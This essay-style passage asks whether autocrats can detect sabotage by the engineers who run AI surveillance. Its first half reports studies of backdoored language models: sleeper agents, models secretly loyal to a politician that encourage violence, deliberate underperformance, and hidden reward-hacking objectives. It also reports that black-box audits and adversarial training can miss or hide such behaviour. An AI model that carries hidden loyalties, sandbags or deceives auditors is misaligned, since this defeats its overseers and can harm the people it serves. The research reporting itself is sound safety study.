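Gunitsky and Schneier assume that a ruler can't check his engineers' work. If they are right, an engineer who means to help a rival is much safer. AI researchers have tested something close to this assumption by planting hidden behaviour in language models and then trying to find it.

The best-known early experiment is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. They trained models to be helpful during evaluation but harmful in other circumstances, such as when their instructions mentioned a certain year. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, note that adversarial training, in which developers provoke a model into misbehaving and then correct it, can hide such behaviour instead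 of removing it. According to *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), these models pass standard safety evaluations. So a ruler could test a system thoroughly before installing it and still approve one that would fail him during a coup.

### Finding a planted behaviour

Investigators who suspect something can find more than standard tests do. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue high scores by exploiting flaws in the grading, and to hide that objective. Three of the four teams that then tried to discover the objective succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

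The result depended on what investigators could examine. Lamerton and Roger write that tools for reading a model's internal activity could recover the objective, but asking the model never worked under realistic conditions. Another game that year used models that deliberately performed below their ability. Sheshadri and colleagues report that "black-box" access (only sending inputs and reading outputs) was not enough to identify them. An engineer who wanted a recognition system to fail at a bad moment would need to plant a similar behaviour.

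Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5. They built 56 models with 14 planted behaviours, each in four versions, and the investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. Some behaviours were fairly innocent, such as flattering the user, but one was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The investigator made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any was right.

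The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0 per cent with the best extra tool, which had a second model write many varied texts for the target to continue. Tools that read the target's internals helped with some models but did not beat the best black-box tools. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate was 22.2 per cent, and no tool improved on conversation by more than about two percentage points. The investigator, Haiku 4.5, was a small model even in 2025, so a stronger one would probably find more. But a disloyal engineer could also use stronger models to test how well he had hidden his work.

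One of the planted behaviours resembled a loyalty to particular people. The model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. Talking to the model rarely exposed this, but when a tool made it write the user's side of the conversation, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator used this clue to identify the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. An auditor might discover which general a model favours in the same way, without guessing his name first.

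### What an alarm is worth

All 56 models had something to find, so Sheshadri and colleagues' results show how an audit could wrongly flag a clean model, but not how often it would. One tool adjusted the models' internal activity to make them more honest, but the models then often reported faults they didn't have. The investigator followed these false leads, and its success rate dropped to 22.3 per cent.

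A ruler needs to know both rates before he acts on an audit. Suppose he thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that his system has a hidden loyalty, and an audit wrongly accuses clean systems 10 per cent of the time. The table shows how likely he should think a hidden loyalty is after the audit, using the lowest and highest success rates above.

| Share of real loyalties the audit finds | Chance of a loyalty after a clean result | Chance after an alarm |
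|---|---|---|
| 22% | 9% | 20% |
| 58% | 5% | 39% |

The weaker kind of audit gives the autocrat little reassurance. Even when the better kind raises an alarm, his engineers are more likely to be innocent than guilty, and if he arrests them, he may lose the only people who can run the system.

Software could try to catch the input that activates a hidden loyalty instead of finding the loyalty in advance. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tests this on models that fill in gaps across a text instead of writing from left to right. Its detector allows false alarms on about 5 per cent of ordinary inputs. At that rate, a police system that read a million ordinary messages a day would raise about 50,000 false alarms.

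### Models secretly loyal to a politician

Lamerton and Roger tested the kind of hidden loyalty that Forethought had warned about. They trained open-weight models of three sizes to favour one politician. When a user held extreme views and acting on them would benefit the politician, the model encouraged the user to act, even violently. Otherwise it behaved like an ordinary assistant. Each model gave this encouragement in about 70 per cent of the test conversations where it was meant to, and in at most 1 per cent of those where a different politician would benefit.

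The researchers then audited the models with five black-box methods, collecting 30 replies per method from each model. Auditors detected nothing when they knew only that the model might have a secret loyalty, or when they knew the circumstances that activated it but not whom it served. When they knew the politician's name, between zero and five of every 30 replies revealed the loyalty, depending on the method and the model.

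These are rates per reply, so an auditor who kept asking about the right person might well notice something. A ruler probably has a short list of people he fears, and his auditors could try every name on it in many different circumstances. Testing 30 names in 100 circumstances, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 60,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider such a search too expensive to be practical, but a state that already scans millions of messages could probably afford it. The search would still fail if the auditors left out the right circumstance, such as a phrase that only the plotters know.

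The auditors would also need to compare their results with those from a model that had no secret training. In one test, Lamerton and Roger gave an automated auditor the politician's name and the circumstances that activated the loyalty. The smallest of the secretly loyal models showed the behaviour in 40 per cent of 20 runs. The same model without any secret training looked loyal in 70 per cent, apparently because it went along with extreme prompts whoever they favoured. An auditor who saw only those transcripts would have wrongly concluded that its makers had trained it to be loyal.

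Comparing the results for different politicians reduces this problem. When the auditors knew the circumstances, 18 per cent of the medium-sized model's replies showed loyalty to the correct politician, against 4 to 8 per cent for four others. But establishing that difference takes many replies and some statistics, so a ruler couldn't confirm it by talking to the model himself.

Screening the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had an AI model rate 100 randomly chosen training conversations for how worrying they looked. When one conversation in eight came from the planted set, five of the seven with the highest rating were planted. When only one in 32 did, one of the three with the highest rating was planted. The samples are tiny, but even one correct warning could start an investigation. The screening also missed some planted conversations. At one in eight, a sample of 100 would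 contain about twelve on average, but only five got the top rating. Lamerton and Roger also caution that more sophisticated attackers could disguise the data.

### The less he owns, the less he sees

Whether a ruler can use these methods depends on how he obtained the model.

| Source of the model | What his auditors can examine | Checks open to them |
|---|---|---|
| A rented closed model | Its replies | Black-box questioning |
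| A downloaded open-weight model | Its replies and internal activity | Questioning and reading the internals |
| His own engineers | All of that, plus training data and work records | Every check, including data screening |

A ruler who rents a model can use only the checks that, in Lamerton and Roger's experiment, found nothing until the auditors knew whom the model served. His auditors would also have to repeat these checks whenever the vendor changed the model. If he downloads a model instead, he usually can't see its training data.

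A ruler whose own engineers trained the model can also look for signs of tampering. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* argues that anyone who plants a loyalty leaves traces in logs, data, changes to the model and the history of the code. Searching for these traces could be more promising than questioning the finished model, because investigators would be looking for something a person did at a particular time. This works only if the suspects don't keep the logs themselves, but in a small team they probably do.

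Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* lists among its open problems how well existing defences work against hidden loyalties and whether tools that read a model's internals can detect them.

### Experts who could not be sure

Even specialists with a cooperative developer have trouble reaching a firm conclusion. In October 2026 METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. A misaligned model is one that might pursue aims its developer didn't intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training.

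They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect any higher risk. Some evidence left out of the public version made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell. A ruler with a few hired engineers would have fewer means of detecting hidden behaviour than Anthropic, which owns its models, data and logs and employs some of the field's leading experts on the subject.

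The comparison has limits. METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, described their review as relatively lightweight, and mostly assessed aims that models acquire by accident. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats deliberately engineered misalignment separately and claims that this risk is also low. But a plotter would want misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, and the report acknowledges that this kind may be harder to find than Anthropic expects.

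Outside auditors may also be unable to show the evidence for their conclusions. In November, METR examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. A ruler who hired auditors to inspect a foreign vendor might get the same kind of report, and would have to trust its conclusions without seeing that evidence.

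### Who checks the auditors?

The people who can carry out these audits are also engineers, and they often know the people whose work they inspect. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not independent enough to restrain Anthropic. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and adds that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR did publish sharp criticism of Anthropic a month later, so these ties didn't silence it. But METR can protect its reputation by publishing, which an auditor who reports secretly to a ruler cannot do.

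An auditor who found a hidden loyalty could report it, take money from the engineer to keep quiet, or tell a rival general how to activate it. He would be in a similar position to Wang Lijun, the Chongqing police chief who kept a recording of a murder confession until he needed it. A ruler who hires an auditor may therefore give dangerous knowledge to one more person.

A dishonest auditor could also invent a hidden loyalty in a model to get rid of a colleague or take over his job. The ruler would see transcripts of the model apparently praising his enemy. The untrained model in Lamerton and Roger's test showed that such transcripts can come from a model nobody has tampered with. The ruler could ask a rival team for a second opinion, but if the teams disagreed, he would have to decide which to believe without understanding the evidence.

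Using AI as the auditor would reduce the number of people involved, but somebody has to train that AI too. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warns that an attacker with access to the training process could also compromise the monitoring model. If one team maintains both the police system and the software that checks it, that software gives little protection against the team.

### Chatbots and cameras

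No public evidence shows a hidden loyalty in a state's surveillance system. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions a leading commercial model that consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions, but this is much less serious than helping him seize power. The experiments all used behaviours that researchers had planted in research models, and it is unclear whether real hidden loyalties would be easier or harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that their narrow training may leave unusually clear traces. But Lamerton and Roger found that their models didn't always act on their loyalty in unfamiliar conversations, and think a well-resourced attacker could make a more reliable one.

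Much police software is also simpler than a language model. Any competent official who had access to the written rules in Xinjiang's IJOP system could check them. A face-recognition system gives a narrow kind of answer, so if a ruler feared that engineers had made it ignore certain officers, he could run photographs of all 2,000 senior officers through it in an afternoon. He might still miss a flaw that appeared only on a certain date or when an officer wore a particular pair of glasses. But he would have a complete list of faces to test, whereas nobody can list every sentence that might trigger a hidden loyalty in a language model.

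An engineer may be able to help a coup without changing the model, by delaying its alerts on their way to the palace. No audit of the model would detect this. The ruler could check for delays by having someone he trusts stage a false threat and timing how long the warning takes to reach him, but this test would miss an engineer who planned to delay alerts only during a real coup.

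## How rulers try to keep engineers and vendors under control

A ruler who can't judge his engineers' work can still influence their choices. He can pay them well, refuse to let them travel, put party officials above their managers, or have rival teams check each other. Spending on such measures gives some idea of how much autocracies fear losing control of technical staff, but only a rough one, because governments also pay engineers well and restrict their travel to help the economy or to keep secrets from other countries.

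### Money, mortgages and a way out of the army

Russia began offering rewards to IT workers and companies on 2 March 2022, six days after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when IT workers were already leaving. Putin told the government to fund higher salaries and better living conditions for the industry's workers, with the stated aim of faster growth, according to the President of Russia's *Executive Order on measures to boost IT industry in Russia* (2022). Accredited companies would pay no profit tax until the end of 2024, according to CMS Law-Now's *Russia announces new tax support measures for IT companies* (2022). Some already paid only 3 per cent, while the general rate was 20 per cent. The prime minister also promised companies three years without inspections and offered their staff cheap mortgages and deferment from military service, according to Tatarstan's Ministry of Digital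 Development in *The Russian government announces new measures to support the IT industry* (2022).

One of the benefits was a loan at 3 per cent, and its terms suggest the government wanted to keep people in their jobs. To qualify, a company had to keep at least 85 per cent of the staff it had on 1 March, raise wages in line with inflation and pay no dividends, according to RUSSOFT's *Government Approved Providing Preferential Loans to IT Companies* (2022).

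For a young man in wartime, staying out of the army may be worth more than a higher salary. Russia's deferment for IT workers first covered men aged 18 to 27, and the government planned to extend it when it raised the upper age for conscription to 30. Interfax's *Russian IT specialists to be deferred from army until aged 30* describes how companies send lists of eligible employees to the digital ministry, which passes them to the Defence Ministry, so the state learns who they are and where they work. An engineer who leaves an accredited company risks losing his deferment, which discourages him from quitting, as an efficiency wage would. The treasury pays nothing directly for the deferment, but the army loses recruits.

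The tax relief is more expensive. Russian IT companies made 1.68 trillion roubles in profit in 2025, according to the state news agency TASS, and accredited companies now pay 5 per cent tax instead of the general 25. If all that profit qualified, the state gave up about 335 billion roubles (4.7 billion dollars) that year. The net cost may be lower because growth in the industry brings in other taxes, according to an article in Russia's *Financial Journal* (2026). The state subsidises only the interest on the mortgages, so they cost less than their size suggests. Tatarstan alone has had about 4,700 since 2022, averaging almost 9 million roubles each, according to the regional ministry's *About 4,700 IT specialists in Tatarstan received preferential IT mortgages* (2026).

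The finance ministry has begun to take some of this money back. Kolyandr and Prokopenko, in *Slaughtering a sacred cow*, report its plan to raise IT companies' social insurance contributions from 7.6 to 15 per cent, which it expected to bring in about 400 billion roubles over three years. The finance minister, Anton Siluanov, said the discount "has fulfilled its purpose" and pointed to the industry's high profits and to salaries two and a half to three times the national average. The ministry also wanted to end a tax exemption for Russian software but postponed this indefinitely, according to Business Magazine's *Minin Indefinitely Postpones VAT Exemption for Purchase of Russian Software* (2025). The digital development minister promised that engineers would keep their mortgages and draft exemption.

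Russia is also trying to train more engineers. To renew its accreditation, a company must now spend at least 3 per cent of its tax savings on IT education, according to B1's *Tax Messenger*. More graduates would eventually make experienced engineers less scarce, so the state would have to offer them less.

### Permission to leave China

China has focused more on stopping its leading AI engineers from leaving. It has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state companies. In March 2025 it reportedly advised AI executives not to visit the United States, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. Controls on senior researchers at DeepSeek spread to other private companies in 2026, and some researchers had to hand their passports to their employers, according to The Next Web's *China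 extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*.

By May some AI founders, researchers and executives in China needed official permission for any foreign trip. Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent* cites unnamed sources who said the authorities chose these people for their importance to the country as well as their rank or employer. In September Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed permission, even for short trips. An engineer whose children are still in China has a strong reason to return from a conference abroad. Newtalk (2026), a Taiwanese news site that summarised the report, says the family restrictions were not a complete ban and might not apply to every restricted person's family.

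A Chinese regulation that took effect on 15 September lets the authorities stop citizens from leaving if they have broken technology-export rules and endangered industrial or technological security. Citizens who commit crimes abroad that endanger national security can also be barred from leaving for six months to three years after they return, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). Human Rights in China points out in HRIC (2026) that embassies and provincial governments help decide who has committed such crimes. An engineer already working abroad might stay there for fear of such a ban.

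Travel limits can reduce what an employer has to pay to keep an engineer. Suppose an engineer could earn 100 from another employer at home or 300 abroad. If he is free to leave the country, his employer may have to offer him nearly 300, but if he isn't, a little over 100 may be enough. But travel limits don't reduce what a rival general would pay him to delay an alert. They may even keep the most discontented engineers in their jobs when they would otherwise have resigned and emigrated.

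The limits may also drive people away earlier. Bloomberg suggests that ambitious engineers may have to choose at the start of their careers between staying in China and leaving. Suppose that 20 of every 100 promising students would normally emigrate, 5 of them at graduation and 15 in mid-career. If the limits stop the 15 but lead 25 students to leave at graduation, the country loses more engineers than before. But people who leave at graduation have not yet worked on anything secret, so the policy may protect secrets even while it reduces the supply of talent. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) quotes Damien Ma, the director of Carnegie China, as saying that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent.

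### Party control of private companies

China also controls engineers through the companies that employ them. The Communist Party's constitution requires a party branch in any company with at least three party members, and the state has bought small stakes in several technology companies. Reuters reported in 2021 that a state-backed company had acquired 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, along with the right to appoint one of its three directors. Such a "golden share" costs little and gives the state far more influence than a 1 per cent stake would give an ordinary shareholder.

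The state used much harsher methods in 2020 and 2021. In November 2020, financial regulators stopped the stock-market launch of Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group, days after Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in a speech. The following April, the competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about 2.8 billion dollars). In July 2021, the internet regulator ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing company Didi, which had just listed its shares in New York. Chinese technology companies lost more than a trillion dollars in market value during the campaign. The government later needed these companies for growth and for competition with the United States, and in February 2025 Xi Jinping invited Ma and other founders to a televised meeting where he promised to support private business.

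The campaign showed that no Chinese company, however rich, could openly defy the party. But a party secretary who sits in on meetings and influences promotions can't tell whether an engineer has altered a recognition system. Like the political officers in Communist armies, he is better placed to hear about a conspiracy than to notice sabotage by one person.

Party control is more effective where officials can see the result. Jennifer Pan, a political scientist at Stanford, told Truex that Chinese AI companies began to block politically sensitive answers after the government required it, and that the regulator regularly publishes the corrections it has ordered. Officials can check compliance by asking a chatbot a forbidden question. But companies may block too much to be safe. Pan was using DeepSeek to plan her relatives' visit to the Great Wall when it deleted the whole conversation because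 Mao Zedong had come up.

### Several vendors instead of one

A ruler can also divide technical work among competing companies, much as he might divide his armed forces. Reuters reported in 2023 that Moscow's face recognition system used algorithms from three Russian companies and one Belarusian one. This arrangement would make it harder for one company to cut off the police's access to face recognition, though the city may only have wanted better prices or more accurate results.

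The protection a ruler gets from rival teams depends on how he uses their reports. Suppose each team has a 5 per cent chance of being disloyal, independently of the others, and a loyal team always reports accurately. The table shows the chance that disloyal engineers could do each kind of damage.

| Arrangement | Hide a real plot | Invent a false one | Copy the archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| One team | 5% | 5% | 5% |
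| Two teams, and the ruler acts if either raises an alarm | 0.25% | 9.75% | 9.75% |
| Two teams, and he acts only if both do | 9.75% | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Three teams, and he follows the majority | 0.7% | 0.7% | 14.3% |

A ruler with two teams who protects himself against missed warnings makes it easier for somebody to frame a loyal general. Three teams protect him against both dangers, but he has to pay for three systems. Every additional team with access to the data makes a leak more likely. Rival teams offer little protection if they all get their pictures from the same data centre.

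Rival engineers also can't fight plotters the way the armed units in De Bruin's study could. They can only warn the ruler. But competing companies have a commercial reason to expose each other's failures, which may make them more alert than colleagues in the same office. The same incentive may also tempt them to invent failures.

A ruler can split the work up instead of duplicating it, so that nobody understands the whole system. An engineer who handles only camera feeds may not know which alerts concern generals, so he would find it hard to hide those alerts. He could still break the feeds, though. Accidental faults would also take longer to repair, because no single person could trace them from beginning to end.

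### Watching and punishing engineers

Russia has both rewarded and imprisoned prominent computer specialists. In 2019 a Moscow military court sentenced Sergei Mikhailov, a senior officer in the FSB's cyber-security centre, to 22 years for treason. It gave 14 years to Ruslan Stoyanov, who had led computer-crime investigations at the antivirus company Kaspersky. Russian media reported that the two men had passed information about a Russian businessman to American investigators. In 2023 another court sentenced Ilya Sachkov, the founder of the cyber-security company Group-IB, to 14 years for treason. The trials were closed, so outsiders can't judge whether the men were guilty.

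Such trials may frighten innocent specialists too. After the FSB arrested three experts on hypersonic flight from one institute in Novosibirsk, their colleagues published an open letter in May 2023. They wrote that they no longer understood how to do their jobs, because any article or conference talk could lead to a charge of treason. A surveillance engineer in the same position might avoid necessary changes, or document every decision so thoroughly that the work slows down. He might also not report a fault he found, in case investigators accused him of causing it.

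A ruler can use software to watch engineers, much as *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* predicts he will watch civil servants. The software could record who opened which files and who changed the code. But engineers often know better than officials what this monitoring misses, and some of them probably run it.

### Fear of betrayal or competition with other states?

Most of these measures make sense even if the ruler has never worried about a coup by engineers. Western companies left Russia in 2022, and the government needed domestic software to replace theirs. Realnoe Vremya's *Why Russia’s IT sector losing tax benefits* presents the benefits as payment for this work. In April 2022, Kazakhstan's digital minister presented similar proposals for draft deferments, cheap loans and tax relief as support for the IT industry (Government of Kazakhstan, 2022). Kazakhstan was not at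 war and had no comparable exodus, but it had put down a large uprising that January, so it is an imperfect example of a government with nothing to fear.

The size of Russia's programme also suggests that it isn't mainly about surveillance. Companies that make mobile apps benefit too. The government may have given up 335 billion roubles of profit tax in 2025. If it cared only about, say, 2,000 people who maintained its security systems, it could have used that money to pay each of them more than 160 million roubles, or over two million dollars. Gunitsky's argument about keeping the whole talent pool would explain such broad rewards, but so would concern about the economy.

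The loan condition and the draft deferment are better evidence that the Kremlin feared losing engineers. When the finance ministry reduced the benefits, it cut what companies received but left the mortgages and deferments that keep individuals in Russia. Still, a ruler can fear losing engineers without suspecting that they will help a rival general. Their departure delays projects and weakens the economy, which is reason enough to reward them for staying.

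Competition with the United States explains China's travel limits even better. The limits cover people doing advanced AI work, apparently because they know things American companies want. Asia Times (2026) describes the September regulation as an effort to stop experienced engineers from leaking knowledge in industries under export controls. If Beijing mainly feared sabotage of its police systems, it would have more reason to confine the engineers who maintain them, even those who do nothing advanced. It may already do so quietly, but the reports are about companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek.

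The campaign against the technology companies is the strongest evidence of a domestic political motive. Ma had publicly challenged the regulators, and Alibaba had money, data and influence that the party did not fully control. But officials also had ordinary reasons to act against monopolies and risky lending. They saw Ma's public influence as the danger, and nothing suggests that they expected his programmers to disable police systems.

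Special treatment for the engineers who run a ruler's surveillance system would be better evidence that he fears them. He might pay them more than equally skilled engineers elsewhere, recruit them from his own family or region, rotate them before they know the system too well, or have a hostile team inspect their code. Rulers have done similar things with generals for centuries. There is no good public evidence that any ruler does this systematically with surveillance engineers, although a security service would have good reason to keep it secret. The known measures show that rulers consider engineers valuable and hard to replace, but they are weak evidence that rulers fear engineers as they fear generals.

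### When AI maintains AI

All these methods may become less important if rulers soon need very few engineers. This is the strongest objection to the claim that automation gives technicians the power soldiers had, and some evidence from AI companies already supports this objection. Claude wrote over 90 per cent of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing described in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, October 2026). Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. That estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work.

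A state that used AI in the same way might not be able to dismiss nine engineers in ten. Suppose twenty maintainers spend half their time writing code and the other half deciding what to change, checking the results and dealing with the police. If AI took over 90 per cent of the coding and nothing else, the state would still need eleven of them. It would need only two if AI took over 90 per cent of all their work. The rise from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months suggests AI may not be limited to coding for long.

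Those two engineers might find it harder to bargain than the original twenty did. If an AI model can read the whole code and explain it to a newcomer, the ruler can replace either of them within days. The model could also help him check his engineers' work, since he could ask it in plain language what they had changed and why.

Although engineers would have less power to demand concessions, either of the two could do more damage through sabotage before anyone stopped him. An engineer who once changed a small part of the system in a week could tell AI to alter all of it in an afternoon, and his colleague would struggle to check the result. Infobae reports that in the third quarter, the average Anthropic engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. At that rate, someone who used to produce 100 lines a day would be responsible for 4,500, far more than he could read carefully.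 He would have to rely on AI to review them, so a fault or hidden loyalty in the reviewing model could affect every change.

The ruler would also depend on whoever made the AI model that maintained his system. If he rented it from abroad, the vendor could cut him off after he had dismissed the engineers who could maintain the system without it. An open-weight model would remove that danger but might still have been secretly trained to serve someone else. In either case, he would have replaced twenty engineers he could arrest with a company in another country. That company might maintain the systems of several rulers, so one disloyal employee could threaten all of them.

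Unlike most autocracies, China could build its own AI model to maintain its police systems. Its leaders would then depend less on the many engineers who maintain local systems and more on a few people at companies like DeepSeek, some of whom already need permission to travel. Davidson and colleagues worry most about the leaders of AI projects, who would have more opportunity to plant a hidden loyalty if their models also maintained the state's other systems. The AI itself might also be unreliable, pursuing aims that neither its makers nor the ruler intended.

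A ruler could also apply the old method of divide and rule to AI models. He might have an American model maintain his system and a Chinese one inspect every change, because two competing companies are unlikely to have built models loyal to the same general. He would still need somebody to settle disagreements between the models.
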